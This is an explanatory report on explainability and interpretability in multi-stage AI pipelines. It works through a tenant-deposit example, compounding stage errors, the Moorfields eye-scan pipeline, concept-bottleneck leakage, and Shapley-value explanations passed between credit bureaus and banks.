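# Explainability and Interpretability in Multi-Stage AI Pipelines

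## What the two words mean, and what a pipeline is

Regulators, engineers and the people affected by decisions want artificial intelligence (AI) systems to be explainable and interpretable. Explainability here means that someone can give reasons for a particular output, such as why a bank refused a loan or why a scan went to a specialist. Interpretability means that people can understand the internal mechanism that produces the outputs. Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, trace the research back to the 1970s, when AI systems were mostly collections of hand-written rules that had become too complicated for their users to follow. They date its revival to 2016. By then neural networks, which learn their own internal rules from data, had become common, and the European Union had just passed a data protection law that many people read as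 granting a right to an explanation.

Many AI systems used in law, medicine and credit are pipelines, in which the output of one stage is the input of the next. A stage can be a model, a search engine, a rule program or a person. An intermediate output is what one stage passes to the next, such as a list of facts or a score. The trace is the record of all the intermediate outputs for one decision. A pipeline can be explainable at one stage and opaque at another, so it rarely makes sense to ask whether a pipeline is explainable without specifying the stage.

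### Should the tenant get the deposit back?

Suppose a tenant moves out on 1 March and the landlord keeps the deposit because of a stained carpet. An invented statute gives landlords 30 days to send an itemised list of deductions, and a landlord who misses the deadline must return the whole deposit. A housing charity answers questions about such disputes with a four-stage pipeline. First, a neural search engine retrieves the statute. A language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, then extracts the facts from the tenant's emails. Next, a program of a few lines applies the rule to those facts. Finally, the pipeline fills in the blanks of a form letter to give the tenant an answer.

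| Stage | What it hands on | Does a reason come with it? | Can people follow the mechanism? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve the statute | One section of the housing code, relevance score 0.83 | No | No |
| Extract the facts | "Moved out 1 March; list sent 14 April", with a sentence quoted from an email for each date | Yes | No |
| Apply the rule | "Return in full" | No | Yes |
| Draft the answer | A letter, with a note of where each entry came from | Yes | Yes |

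The rule program counts 44 days, compares 44 with 30 and prints its verdict. Any programmer could check it in a minute, but a tenant who receives only the verdict isn't given a reason for it. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) similarly argue in *Bridging the Transparency Gap* that linear regression, a formula that adds up weighted inputs, is not explainable on its own. A reasonably skilled user understands how it works, but its weights would probably mean nothing to a layperson. Adding one line of code to the rule program to print "44 days is more than 30" would give the tenant a reason. There is no similarly simple fix for the language model, which supplies a reason for each date but whose inner workings nobody at the charity understands.

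The trace of this decision is useful because it is short and anyone can read it. If the search engine has fetched the statute for commercial leases, a housing lawyer will notice at a glance. But the trace doesn't show what happened inside a stage. If the emails also mention an envelope that the landlord posted on 28 March, within the deadline, that envelope may have held the list. The language model may have considered the envelope and ruled it out, or missed it, or it may simply pick the latest date in any file. All three mechanisms leave the same trace, but they will give different results for the next tenant. The step-by-step reasoning that some language models write out before they answer has the same limit. A reader can trace the text while the process behind it stays opaque, as projectvail puts it in *Building a Vocabulary for AI Assurance*.

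Explaining each stage also doesn't explain the whole pipeline. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, argue that methods designed for single, static models are inadequate when a system works through many dependent steps, because a small early mistake can cascade. If the commercial statute allows 60 days, then the extraction and the comparison of 44 with 60 are correct, and the letter reports both accurately, but the tenant still loses money that the law entitles them to recover.

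Real systems mix their stages in a similar way. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, built a pipeline that rates the credibility of websites. Four language-model modules judge each article for factual accuracy, propaganda, political bias and misleading headlines, and each module writes a justification for its label. The pipeline then gives more weight to labels from recent articles and passes the totals to a decision tree, a short chart of yes-or-no questions that people can follow. The modules' labels had correlations between 0.82 and 0.96 with the majority vote of three human annotators. These correlations measure only the labels, so a module could attach a poor justification to a correct label without lowering them.

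### Other people's definitions

Many researchers who study language models use definitions close to those above. For example, *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) separates "local explainability", which concerns a model's output on one prompt, from "mechanistic interpretability", which concerns its inner workings. Elsewhere the meanings of the two words vary, so readers have to check how each document uses them.

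The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the two words nearly the other way round. Its report *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (NISTIR 8367; Broniatowski, 2021) reserves "explanation" for a description of the mechanism that led to an output, and "interpretation" for what the output means to the person who has to act on it. In the report's example of a car with its check-engine light on, the explanation is that the car's software detected an irregular flow of fuel, and the interpretation is that the driver should see a mechanic.

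The reversal is not exact, as another of Broniatowski's examples shows. An algorithm recommends rejecting a rental applicant. In Broniatowski's terms, the explanation is the coefficients of a statistical formula and the sum that puts the applicant below the threshold. The interpretation is that the applicant looks like a risk because they have no rental history, and should therefore build one. Most people would call this interpretation a reason for the decision, so it falls under explainability as defined here.

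NIST kept this usage in AI 100-1, its framework for managing AI risks. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the framework, associates explainability with "how" a system made a decision, and interpretability with "why" it made the decision and what the decision means to the user. NIST is now revising the framework.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin draws a different contrast, using the words for two kinds of model. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) calls a model interpretable if its designers have restricted its form, for instance to a handful of rules, so that people can use and understand it. "Explainable" machine learning means leaving a black box as it is and building a second model to explain it.

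Many authors see no difference between the two terms. Beaudouin and colleagues treat them as synonyms because the dictionary defines "interpret" as "explain", though they note that some practitioners use "interpretability" for an expert's grasp of the whole algorithm and "explainability" for the account of one decision that an end user gets. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026), a software engineering paper, defines interpretability as a system's ability to provide meaning in terms a human understands, and explainability as its ability to provide information that helps a human understand the system. Under the EU's AI Act, organisations that deploy high-risk systems should be able to "interpret" the systems' output. *GFGE* (2026), a recent attempt to unify the field's methods, calls the two concepts "remarkably fragmented".

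The choice of definition affects what someone must do to comply with a requirement. If a contract calls for an "explainable" deposit pipeline, handing over the rule program's code and an account of how the other stages work could be enough under NIST's definition. Under the definition used here, the tenant must also get the sentence about the 44 days.

### Faithful, plausible, and merely justified

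An explanation of a system's output is faithful if it accurately describes what produced that output. It is plausible if it convinces its reader, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers keep confusing the two and that the confusion is dangerous. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since the judge would rely on it.

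An explanation can help people make better decisions even if it is false, so better decisions don't show that an explanation is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system that highlights words in a text, supposedly to show what its answer rests on. It highlights random nouns and verbs when the answer is right, and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users will soon trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions will improve, although none of the highlights show what the answer rests on. For the same reason, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should exclude human opinions about the quality of an explanation.

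A tester can check an explanation by changing the input. If the explanation names certain words as decisive, the tester deletes them and runs the model again. If the output stays the same, the explanation is doubtful. In the deposit case, the charity could remove the email that the language model quoted for 14 April. If the model still returns 14 April, it may not have relied on the quoted sentence. The test is inconclusive, however, because the date may also appear in a later email, in which case deleting either one alone would change nothing. Partly because of such complications, Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will ever be strictly faithful, and propose measuring degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and inputs.

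Two related terms differ from these. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method or model, after the process it explains has produced the output. It can be faithful to that process, but the way it is made doesn't guarantee this. A justification gives reasons that show a decision to be right or lawful, whatever process led to it. Gyevnar and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that stops for a pedestrian: "it was the lawful and safe thing to do" justifies the stop but doesn't explain how camera images led to a braking command. Similarly, a lawyer could fully justify returning the deposit without knowing anything about the charity's pipeline.

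An explanation can also be accurate when the decision is wrong. If a model gives the wrong date because it took it from the wrong email, an explanation that says so is accurate. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, NIST, 2021) distinguishes decision accuracy from explanation accuracy, and notes that researchers have standard measures for decision accuracy but are still developing them for explanation accuracy.

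### Should one explain a black box or replace it?

Rudin argues for replacing the black box, at least where decisions seriously affect people's lives. Rudin reasons that a post-hoc explanation cannot match the original model perfectly, because if it did, it would be equivalent to the model and could be used in its place. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time, for example, is wrong in a tenth of cases, and nobody knows which. On Rudin's view, one can then trust neither the explanation nor the model behind it.

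Agreement is not enough, because two models can produce the same outputs in different ways. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that doesn't. The explanation "the system predicts your arrest because you are black" could therefore match the scores well and still be wrong about how COMPAS calculates them.

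Rudin calls it a myth that black boxes are much more accurate than interpretable models on data with meaningful columns, such as age or number of past offences. On records from Broward County, Florida, three rules did about as well as COMPAS, which uses 130 or more factors. The rules predict arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. Rudin suggests a law against deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well.

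The step from "wrong a tenth of the time" to "cannot be trusted" seems too quick. People routinely use evidence that is right nine times in ten, provided they know the rate, and this is roughly what Jacovi and Goldberg want to make possible with their degrees of faithfulness. The argument is also strongest against explanations of a model's entire behaviour, which most methods do not attempt. According to *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026), existing methods are not designed to be completely faithful to everything a practical system does, and many describe only its behaviour around a single input. An explanation such as "Without this email the answer would have been different" can be true without reproducing the whole model. The COMPAS point holds up better, because it shows that a close match between outputs is no evidence of a match between reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg also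 caution Rudin's side that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" has to be tested, and later work cast doubt on at least one popular candidate, the attention weights inside language models.

The more serious difficulty is that the choice may no longer be available. In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) shares Rudin's low opinion of post-hoc methods but objects that the advice dates from a time when one could still choose between a black box and something simpler. "One cannot replace an LLM [large language model] with a decision tree", Leonelli writes. Three rules about age and prior offences can predict arrests, but a task like going through a tenant's emails can't be reduced to three rules. Researchers also cannot yet determine how these models work by examining their internals. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes the results of such attempts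 as partial explanations of processes simpler than the models' high-level abilities. Some researchers are trying to build language models that are interpretable from the start, as the title of *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) indicates.

Leonelli's own proposal is a pipeline. A language model reads a claimant's file and proposes values for a fixed list of variables, which for a welfare benefit would include employment status, income, residency and contribution record. A Bayesian network then checks whether the proposed values are consistent with each other. The network is a diagram in which experts have recorded how the variables depend on each other and with what probabilities. If the values conflict, the network sends a query back to the language model. Otherwise it calculates how likely the claimant is to be eligible, and another language model puts the result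 into prose. Someone who disagrees can challenge a particular link in the diagram.

The proposal offers a design and a worked scenario but no tested system, and Leonelli acknowledges that translating ordinary language into the network's variables remains unsolved. The extraction stage of the deposit pipeline performs the same translation. The network can catch facts that contradict each other, but not a wrong date that fits with everything else. Still, the design suggests that Rudin's advice can be applied stage by stage. Comparing 44 with 30 doesn't require a language model, and if a charity uses one for that step, Rudin's objection applies in full.

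### What counts as a correct output

So far this report has used "right" and "wrong" without defining them. In practice somebody has to choose an operational definition of correctness, which is a stated test for whether an output counts as correct. The international standard that NIST quotes defines accuracy as closeness to the true values or to "the values accepted as being true", and most of the difficulty is in deciding which values to accept. Four kinds of test cover most systems.

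- The output may have to match a recorded outcome. The charity could compare its pipeline's answers with what courts ordered in past deposit disputes. Models like COMPAS face this kind of test, the outcome being a new arrest. Records have their own gaps: most tenants never sue, and an arrest is not the same as an offence.
- It may have to agree with experts. Three housing lawyers read the file and the majority view counts as the truth. Eldifrawi and colleagues used annotators this way for their modules, and the published ratings of an organisation that reviews news sites for their final scores.
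- It may need support in a cited source. The letter cites section 12 for the 30-day deadline, and somebody looks up whether section 12 contains it. An output that passes has groundedness.
- A formal checker may have to accept it. This is a program that verifies mechanically whether the conclusion follows from the facts and rules it received.

These tests can disagree about the same letter. If parliament shortened the deadline last year and the search engine fetched the old text, the letter is grounded in its source, but any housing lawyer would reject it. If the landlord did post the list on 28 March, a formal checker will still accept "return in full" because that conclusion follows from the date the checker was given. A court might order the deposit's return for some other reason, and the letter would then count as correct when compared with the record.

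Whichever test one picks, validation means measuring how often a system passes it on samples from its intended use. The source of the samples matters because the charity can infer little from a 95% success rate on disputes in one city about how the system will perform in a city with a different housing code.

### How errors add up, and why they sometimes don't

Suppose the charity validates each of the four stages separately and finds each right 95% of the time. If errors are independent, the chance that all four stages are right on a given case is 0.95^4, or about 81.5%. In general, with N stages that each fail with probability ε, the chance is (1 − ε)^N. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves this formula and an upper bound of e^(−εN), which is 81.9% for the deposit pipeline. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) gives the example of ten steps that are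 each right 90% of the time, which are all right only about 35% of the time. For all four stages of the deposit pipeline to be right in 95% of cases, each would have to be right about 98.7% of the time.

The same arithmetic applies to stages carried out by people. Rudin notes that if clerks mistype 1% of the entries on the COMPAS form, more than half of all forms will contain an error. If the form had exactly 130 entries and the errors were independent, the share would be 73%.

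Independence is a strong assumption, and *Toward Epistemic Stability* warns that language models violate it, because correlated errors can make the true figure higher or lower than the formula gives. With four stages that are each right 95% of the time, the true figure can range from 80%, if no two stages ever fail on the same case, to 95%, if they all fail on the same cases, perhaps because those emails are messy. The assumption is unnecessary if each stage's success rate is measured only on cases where every earlier stage was right. The pipeline's success rate is then exactly the product of the stages' rates, which for four stages at 95% is 81.5%.

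But 81.5% is the chance that every stage is right, and the final answer can be right even when a stage is wrong. If the language model extracts 12 April where the email has 14 April, the program counts 42 days, which is still more than 30, so the verdict doesn't change. Two mistakes can also cancel out. With only two possible verdicts, a stage given meaningless input will still reach the correct one fairly often. A later stage can also correct an earlier mistake if it has the information to do so.

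Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested how much that last condition matters in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*. They split arithmetic word problems among four language-model stages (extract, set up, compute, format) and always planted a wrong value in the extraction stage's output. When each later stage saw only its predecessor's message, one of the models, Qwen3-14B, got about 21% of 120 problems right. When the three later stages could also see the original problem, it got 60%. Accuracy rose on all four models tested. It did not recover this way in a control that blanked out the words of the problem, so the benefit came from the content and not from a longer prompt. Adding an "inspector" stage helped only if the inspector could also see the original problem; without it, the inspector changed no results on two of the models. By the same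 logic, a human reviewer who gets the trace of a deposit decision but not the tenant's emails would have difficulty catching a wrong date.

Conversely, each stage can follow its instructions and the answer can still be wrong. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, measured what pipelines lose at the hand-offs, without planting any errors. On 200 competition-style maths problems, the model gemma-3-12B solved 15.0% when each stage received only the previous stage's output, 55.5% when every stage also received the problem, and 79.5% when it did the whole task in one go. Much of the loss came from what a stage left out. In one three-stage version, a stage told to list the numerical quantities listed them but left out the relations between them, which the next stage needed. Telling it to keep those relations cut the loss from 36.5 percentage points to 7.0. The deposit pipeline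 has the same weakness. Its extraction stage lists two dates, so if the tenant agreed by text message to give the landlord an extra month, the later stages won't receive that information.

Both experiments tested modest-sized open models (at most 24 billion parameters) on mathematics, so the numbers may be quite different for a legal pipeline that uses the strongest current models. The mechanism should still apply, because no model can use a fact it never receives. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) found something similar with other models and tasks. In its experiments, most failures that a pipeline never recovered from began with a flawed plan in the first step, and well-structured hand-offs improved accuracy.

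Anyone validating a pipeline therefore has to measure both the share of correct final answers and the share of correct traces, because the two can differ. The tenant whose letter says 12 April will get the right advice, but if the case goes to court, the tenant will be quoting a date that the landlord can show to be wrong.

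## An eye-scan system with a readable middle stage

A trace helps people check a pipeline only if they can read it, so some designers choose a readable intermediate output first and build the stages around it. An early medical example comes from the AI company DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes two neural networks that together recommend how soon a patient should see a retina specialist.

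The pipeline starts with an optical coherence tomography (OCT) scan, a three-dimensional image of the back of the eye made with near-infrared light. The first network labels every point of the scan with one of 15 classes, which cover normal anatomy, signs of disease such as fluid, and image artefacts. This produces a tissue map that an eye doctor can read. The second network receives the map but not the scan. It outputs a probability for each of four referrals (urgent, semi-urgent, routine, observation only) and for ten additional diagnoses.

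To train the first network, eye doctors marked the tissue types by hand on about three of the 128 slices in each of 877 scans, which took about as much work as marking 21 scans completely. The second network needed no hand-marked scans but far more patients. The team ran 14,884 scans from 7,621 patients through the first network and paired each resulting map with the patient's diagnosis and the right referral.

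The team trained five copies of each network from different random starting points. Each first-stage copy produces its own map, each second-stage copy assesses all five maps, and the pipeline averages the 25 results. The five maps agree except where the scan is ambiguous, so a doctor can see which parts are doubtful.

### How often the referrals were right

Graders used the full records of 997 other patients, including what happened after the first visit, to determine the correct referral for each, so the standard was close to a recorded outcome. The pipeline got 5.5% of the referrals wrong. Four retina specialists and four optometrists from Moorfields judged the same scans. The best two specialists got 6.7% and 6.8% wrong, and the other six experts got between 10% and 24.1% wrong, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence and Ophthalmology*.

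When the experts also had a photograph of the retina and the patient's notes, as they would in a clinic, five of the eight came close to the pipeline's error rate, and the other three remained significantly worse. The pipeline never recommended only observation for a patient who needed an urgent referral.

The readable map did not reduce accuracy. As a control, the team trained a network that went straight from scan to referral, and it also got 5.5% wrong. The map did require people to draw on 877 scans, which the control didn't need.

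### A different scanner

The map proved most useful when the team switched to another manufacturer's scanner. On 116 patients, the error rate rose to 46.6%. Tissue looked different in the new images, and the first network labelled some of it as extra layers of retina. The failure was easy to spot because the five copies of that network produced very different maps.

The team then marked up 152 scans from the new machine, retrained the first network on scans from both machines, and left the second network unchanged. The error rate fell to 3.4%, or four of 116 patients. The sample is too small to show that the pipeline did better on the new machine than on the original, but the repair clearly worked, and it required no new referral labels. A single network would have produced no map showing where the problem was, and retraining it would presumably have taken many new scans with known outcomes.

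### What a doctor can check

A doctor can compare the map with the scan, slice by slice. If the map shows fluid where the scan has only a shadow, the doctor can disregard the referral. De Fauw and colleagues suggest doing this when a poor-quality scan produces an obviously wrong map.

Nobody can follow how the first network arrives at "fluid", or why the second turns a particular map into "semi-urgent" and not "routine". The map is therefore only a partial explanation, since it shows what the first network found but the doctor has to guess how the second weighed those findings. A specialist who sees fluid on the map and "urgent" beside it will assume that the fluid was decisive. This explanation is plausible, but it may not be faithful to how the second network reached its result. A tester could check by erasing the fluid from the map and running the second network again.

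The 5.5% also counts only referrals, so, as with the wrong date in the deposit case, it doesn't reveal how many maps contained mistakes.

### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) generalized the idea in *Concept Bottleneck Models* and named the Moorfields pipeline as a forerunner. In a concept bottleneck model, experts first list the concepts they use, such as "bone spur" or "narrow joint space" for a knee x-ray. A first network *g* turns the image *x* into a score for each concept, and a second network *f* makes the final prediction, *f*(*g*(*x*)), from those scores alone.

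These models were about as accurate as ordinary networks. Koh and colleagues had them grade arthritis in knee x-rays from 0 to 3, using ten concepts. The typical error was 0.42 of a grade, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network. On photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 concepts such as wing colour, the best concept model misidentified the species 19.9% of the time, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network.

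Users can also correct these models. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact, they can change that score, and the second network recalculates the grade. When Koh and colleagues replaced just two of the ten knee scores with a radiologist's readings, the typical error fell to about 0.3. But one version of the model, trained mainly to predict the grade, became slightly less accurate when they corrected its concept scores, which would be surprising if those scores represented only what their labels describe.

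### Two patients with the same label

The scores can contain information beyond what their labels describe, a problem known as concept leakage. Suppose an eye clinic uses a model with one concept, "fluid under the retina". The first network gives a score between 0 and 1, and the doctor's screen displays "fluid" if the score is above 0.5. Of every 100 patients with fluid, 20 also have bleeding, which is not on the list of concepts. Fluid alone calls for a semi-urgent referral, and fluid with bleeding for an urgent one. The blood blurs the scan, so these patients get lower fluid scores. The second network learns from past cases that scores between 0.5 and 0.8 go with urgent referrals.

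| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeding (not on the list) | No | Yes |
| Fluid score | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| What the doctor reads | "Fluid" | "Fluid" |
| Referral | Semi-urgent | Urgent |

Both referrals are right, but the doctor gets the same explanation for two different decisions, and the explanation for patient B omits what made the difference. A second network that received only the label "fluid" would have to treat the two patients alike. It would do best by calling everyone with fluid semi-urgent, which is right for 80 patients in 100. With the exact scores, the second network can be right for all 100. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the accuracy a model achieves beyond the best possible use of the true concept labels. Here, leakage is 20 percentage points.

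Leakage also interferes with corrections. Suppose the doctor looks at patient B's scan, agrees that there is fluid and sets the score to 1. The referral then drops from urgent to semi-urgent, so a correct entry has made the decision worse.

### Leakage in experiments

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, produced the effect in a model that used two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. They removed all fours and fives from the data, so both concepts were false for every image. A model that relied on them should have done no better than chance, but it was right 69% of the time. The score for "is a 4" depends on how far an image lies from the network's boundary between fours and other digits, so it preserves a good deal of information about what the image looks like.

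The first network had learned its concepts before the odd-or-even task was introduced, so nothing in its training rewarded it for passing on extra information. Training both networks together adds that reward. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of a model with the concepts "fur" and "tail", which can't separate cats from dogs. The first network can learn to score "fur" slightly higher than "tail" for cats and slightly lower for dogs, and the second network can learn to use the difference. In the paper's experiment with bird photographs, one jointly trained model got all 112 concepts right for only 0.1% of the photographs but named the right species for 82.1%.

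The usual training method allows all of this because it requires the score to predict the concept but doesn't stop the score from containing other information. To prevent this, *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) also requires the concept to predict the score. Patients A and B in the clinic example would then have to get nearly the same score, because they have the same label.

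### Does the tissue map leak?

The Moorfields pipeline has two safeguards against leakage. The second network receives one definite label for each point, without a score, so no score is hidden from the doctor the way 0.62 was hidden behind "fluid". The first network learned to draw maps without any information about referrals.

But enough definite labels together can still carry more information than their names suggest. Mahinpei and colleagues gave a model 100 meaningless yes-or-no concepts, each made by randomly splitting a set of digit images in two. The model told odd digits from even ones 78% of the time using only these labels, and 92% of the time using the corresponding scores. The map that the Moorfields team passed to the second network has about 4.5 million points. Its shapes and speckles could reflect a patient's age or the quality of the image, and the second network could use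 these patterns without any doctor noticing.

The scanner experiment is some evidence against the worst version of this worry. If the second network had relied on quirks that the original scanner left in the maps, it would probably have failed on maps from the new scanner. But patterns that come from the patients rather than the scanner could have appeared in both sets of maps.

De Fauw and colleagues note that their map may not contain enough information for some other diseases. They suggest adding channels for continuous features, such as the degree of inflammation. These channels could well help, but they would also bring back the kind of exact values that leakage depends on.

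### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to round every score to yes or no before passing it on. On artificial data whose concepts reveal nothing about the answer, *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) found that rounding brought accuracy down to about 50%, no better than guessing. On realistic tasks, the loss of accuracy is a real drawback. Havasi and colleagues measured it on the birds and on hospital records, where the task was to predict a score from 0 to 15 used to warn staff of a patient's decline. They recovered most or all of the lost accuracy by having the model predict concepts one after another, each in light of the earlier ones, so that "fur" makes "scales" unlikely. On the hospital data, this made each round of training about seven times slower.

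| Remedy | Task | Accuracy with leakage | Accuracy with the remedy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no labels | Birds, 112 concepts | 82.7% | 79.5% | Havasi and colleagues |
| Yes-or-no labels | Hospital records, 22 concepts | 48.0% | 46.6% | Havasi and colleagues |
| Yes-or-no labels, predicted in sequence | Birds, 112 concepts | 82.7% | 81.7% | Havasi and colleagues |
| Yes-or-no labels, predicted in sequence | Hospital records, 22 concepts | 48.0% | 48.5% | Havasi and colleagues |
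| Second network trained only on true labels | Birds, 22 concepts | 73.3% | 47.6% | Espinosa Zarlenga |

The last row, from Espinosa Zarlenga's *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), shows why the loss of accuracy can be much larger. Havasi and colleagues used lists of concepts that were sufficient for the task. Espinosa Zarlenga kept only 22 of the bird concepts, too few to identify the species, and argues that real lists are usually incomplete in this way. The second network of the leaky model in that comparison receives the 22 concept scores and, through an open side channel, another 500 unnamed numbers.

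Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that designers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. The method penalises the model during training for any wrong answer it gives after all its concepts are set to their true values. The resulting model predicted the concepts about as well as the non-leaky one and, for a typical species, gave the most weight to nearly the same five concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga adds that when the list of concepts is incomplete, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions.

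That last point seems to confuse explaining the bird with explaining the output. If a second network receives only 22 labels, it may well name the wrong species, but those labels are all the information it had. With the side channel, someone who reads the 22 labels doesn't see the numbers that account for most of the 26-point gain. A patient might reasonably prefer the more accurate model, but the reason to trust it would then be its measured error rate, and reading the concepts would add less than it appears to.

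Correcting only some of a model's concepts can still make its predictions worse. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that a busy user will correct only a few. They took bird models trained with Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty and corrected 50 concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. In 91.2% of the orders, the average error at some point was higher than with no corrections at all. Adding a second penalty, for any single correction that makes the prediction worse, reduced this to 51.4% and made the worst setbacks much smaller. Accuracy hardly changed (78.2% before, 78.1% after).

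Designers also need a way to tell whether a model leaks. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) scrambles the concept data and measures how much accuracy remains. A model that depends on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance, or 10% with ten kinds of image. In these experiments, a popular type of model that uses continuous scores leaked strongly, while the paper's own design showed no sign of leakage. But a low leakage score doesn't prove that a model's explanation is good. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one type of model had a leakage score of almost zero because it predicted the answer from the image and made little use of its concepts.

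### Medical imaging in 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still studying concept models, and much of their work concerns leakage. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) calls it the most fundamental drawback of models that learn concepts from labelled examples. Medical researchers have applied the design beyond knees and eyes. *When Lower Harm Misleads* (2026), an audit of concept corrections, cites 2024 work on finding lesions in breast ultrasound and diagnosing appendicitis in children. But most of the leakage measurements described here come from birds, digits and everyday photographs, so a hospital would have to measure a remedy's drawbacks on its own scans.

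Eye researchers can also take a large network that has already learned general features from many retinal images and adapt it to a specific task. This newer approach needs no list of concepts. In *Fine Tuning RETFound with Clinically Guided Foveal ROI for Automated DRIL Classification*, Chakrapani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) adapted a network called RETFound to detect disorganised inner layers of the retina in people with diabetes. They applied medical knowledge by choosing to focus on the centre of the retina, whereas De Fauw and colleagues had eye doctors draw the tissues by hand.

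## Credit scores passed from one company to another

At Moorfields one team controlled both networks, so it could trace a fault to the first network and retrain it. In consumer lending, different companies often own the stages and keep their models secret from each other. A credit bureau collects data on people's debts and payments and calculates a score from it. A bank buys the score and puts it into its own model, together with the applicant's income and other details. If the bank refuses the loan, it can truthfully say that the score was too low, but it generally doesn't know why. The bureau does know, but it hasn't seen the rest of the application.

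A credit score is also much harder to check than a tissue map, because an applicant who learns that their score is 560 has nothing to compare it with.

Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022) propose a way for the bank and the bureau to produce a joint explanation without showing each other their models, in *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*. Their method builds on the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work among the participants. They point out that companies compute scores for nearly every American consumer, and that a single data broker in a 2014 government study held 3,000 categories of data on almost everyone.

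### Shapley values

When researchers apply the formula to a model, the participants are the model's inputs. What they divide is the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its output for a baseline, such as another applicant who serves as a reference. Start with the reference applicant's data and swap in the real applicant's values one at a time. Each swap changes the output by some amount. Because that amount can depend on which values are already in place, the formula averages over every possible order:

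φᵢ = (1/m!) × Σ [f(B ∪ {i}) − f(B)]

Here φᵢ is the share of input i, and m is the number of inputs. The sum runs over all m! orders of the inputs. B is the set of inputs that come before i in a given order, and f(B) is the model's output when only the inputs in B have the real applicant's values.

According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), this is the only method of its kind with all four of the following properties. The shares add up to the whole difference (efficiency). Two inputs that always have the same effect get the same share (symmetry). An input that never changes the output gets a share of zero (uninformativeness). If a model is the sum of two other models, each input's share is the sum of its shares in those two models (additivity).

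*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out that researchers can set up the division in different ways, which produce different Shapley values for the same model. This makes the uniqueness less helpful than it sounds. The main choice is what to put in place of a value that has not yet been swapped in. One version uses values that are typical of people who resemble the applicant in the other respects. An input that the model never reads, such as a postcode, can then get a share merely because it correlates with one that the model does read, so a bank could seem to rely on postcodes when it ignores them.

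Chen and colleagues use the version that takes the missing values from reference applicants regardless of correlations, so an input the model doesn't read always gets zero. But some of the resulting combinations describe people who couldn't exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history, and the model's output for them may mean little.

### Passing the shares back through the chain

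Suppose the bank's model gives the reference applicant a 70% chance of repaying and the real applicant 40%. The bank computes Shapley values for its own model and finds that the low credit score accounts for 20 points of the 30-point difference, and high debt for the other 10. It sends the number 20 to the bureau.

The bureau's model scored the reference applicant at 680 and the real applicant at 560. Using its Shapley values, the bureau attributes 90 points of that gap to a missed payment and 30 to a short credit history. It divides the bank's 20 points in the same ratio, 15 to 5, and sends both numbers back. The bank can now tell the applicant that the missed payment lowered the bank's score by 15 points, the debt by 10 and the short history by 5.

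In general, the bureau multiplies each of its own shares by the bank's share for the score, then divides by the gap between the applicant's score and a reference applicant's score. If the gap is zero, the bureau sets the result to zero. The companies repeat this for many reference applicants and average the results. They have to agree on the reference applicants, but neither has to reveal its model. This method, called G-DeepSHAP, works for chains of any length.

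Chen and colleagues prove that the shares add up to the full difference at every stage. If every model in the chain is a simple weighted sum, the shares also equal the Shapley values of the whole chain. Otherwise they are an approximation, which the paper describes as biased but fast.

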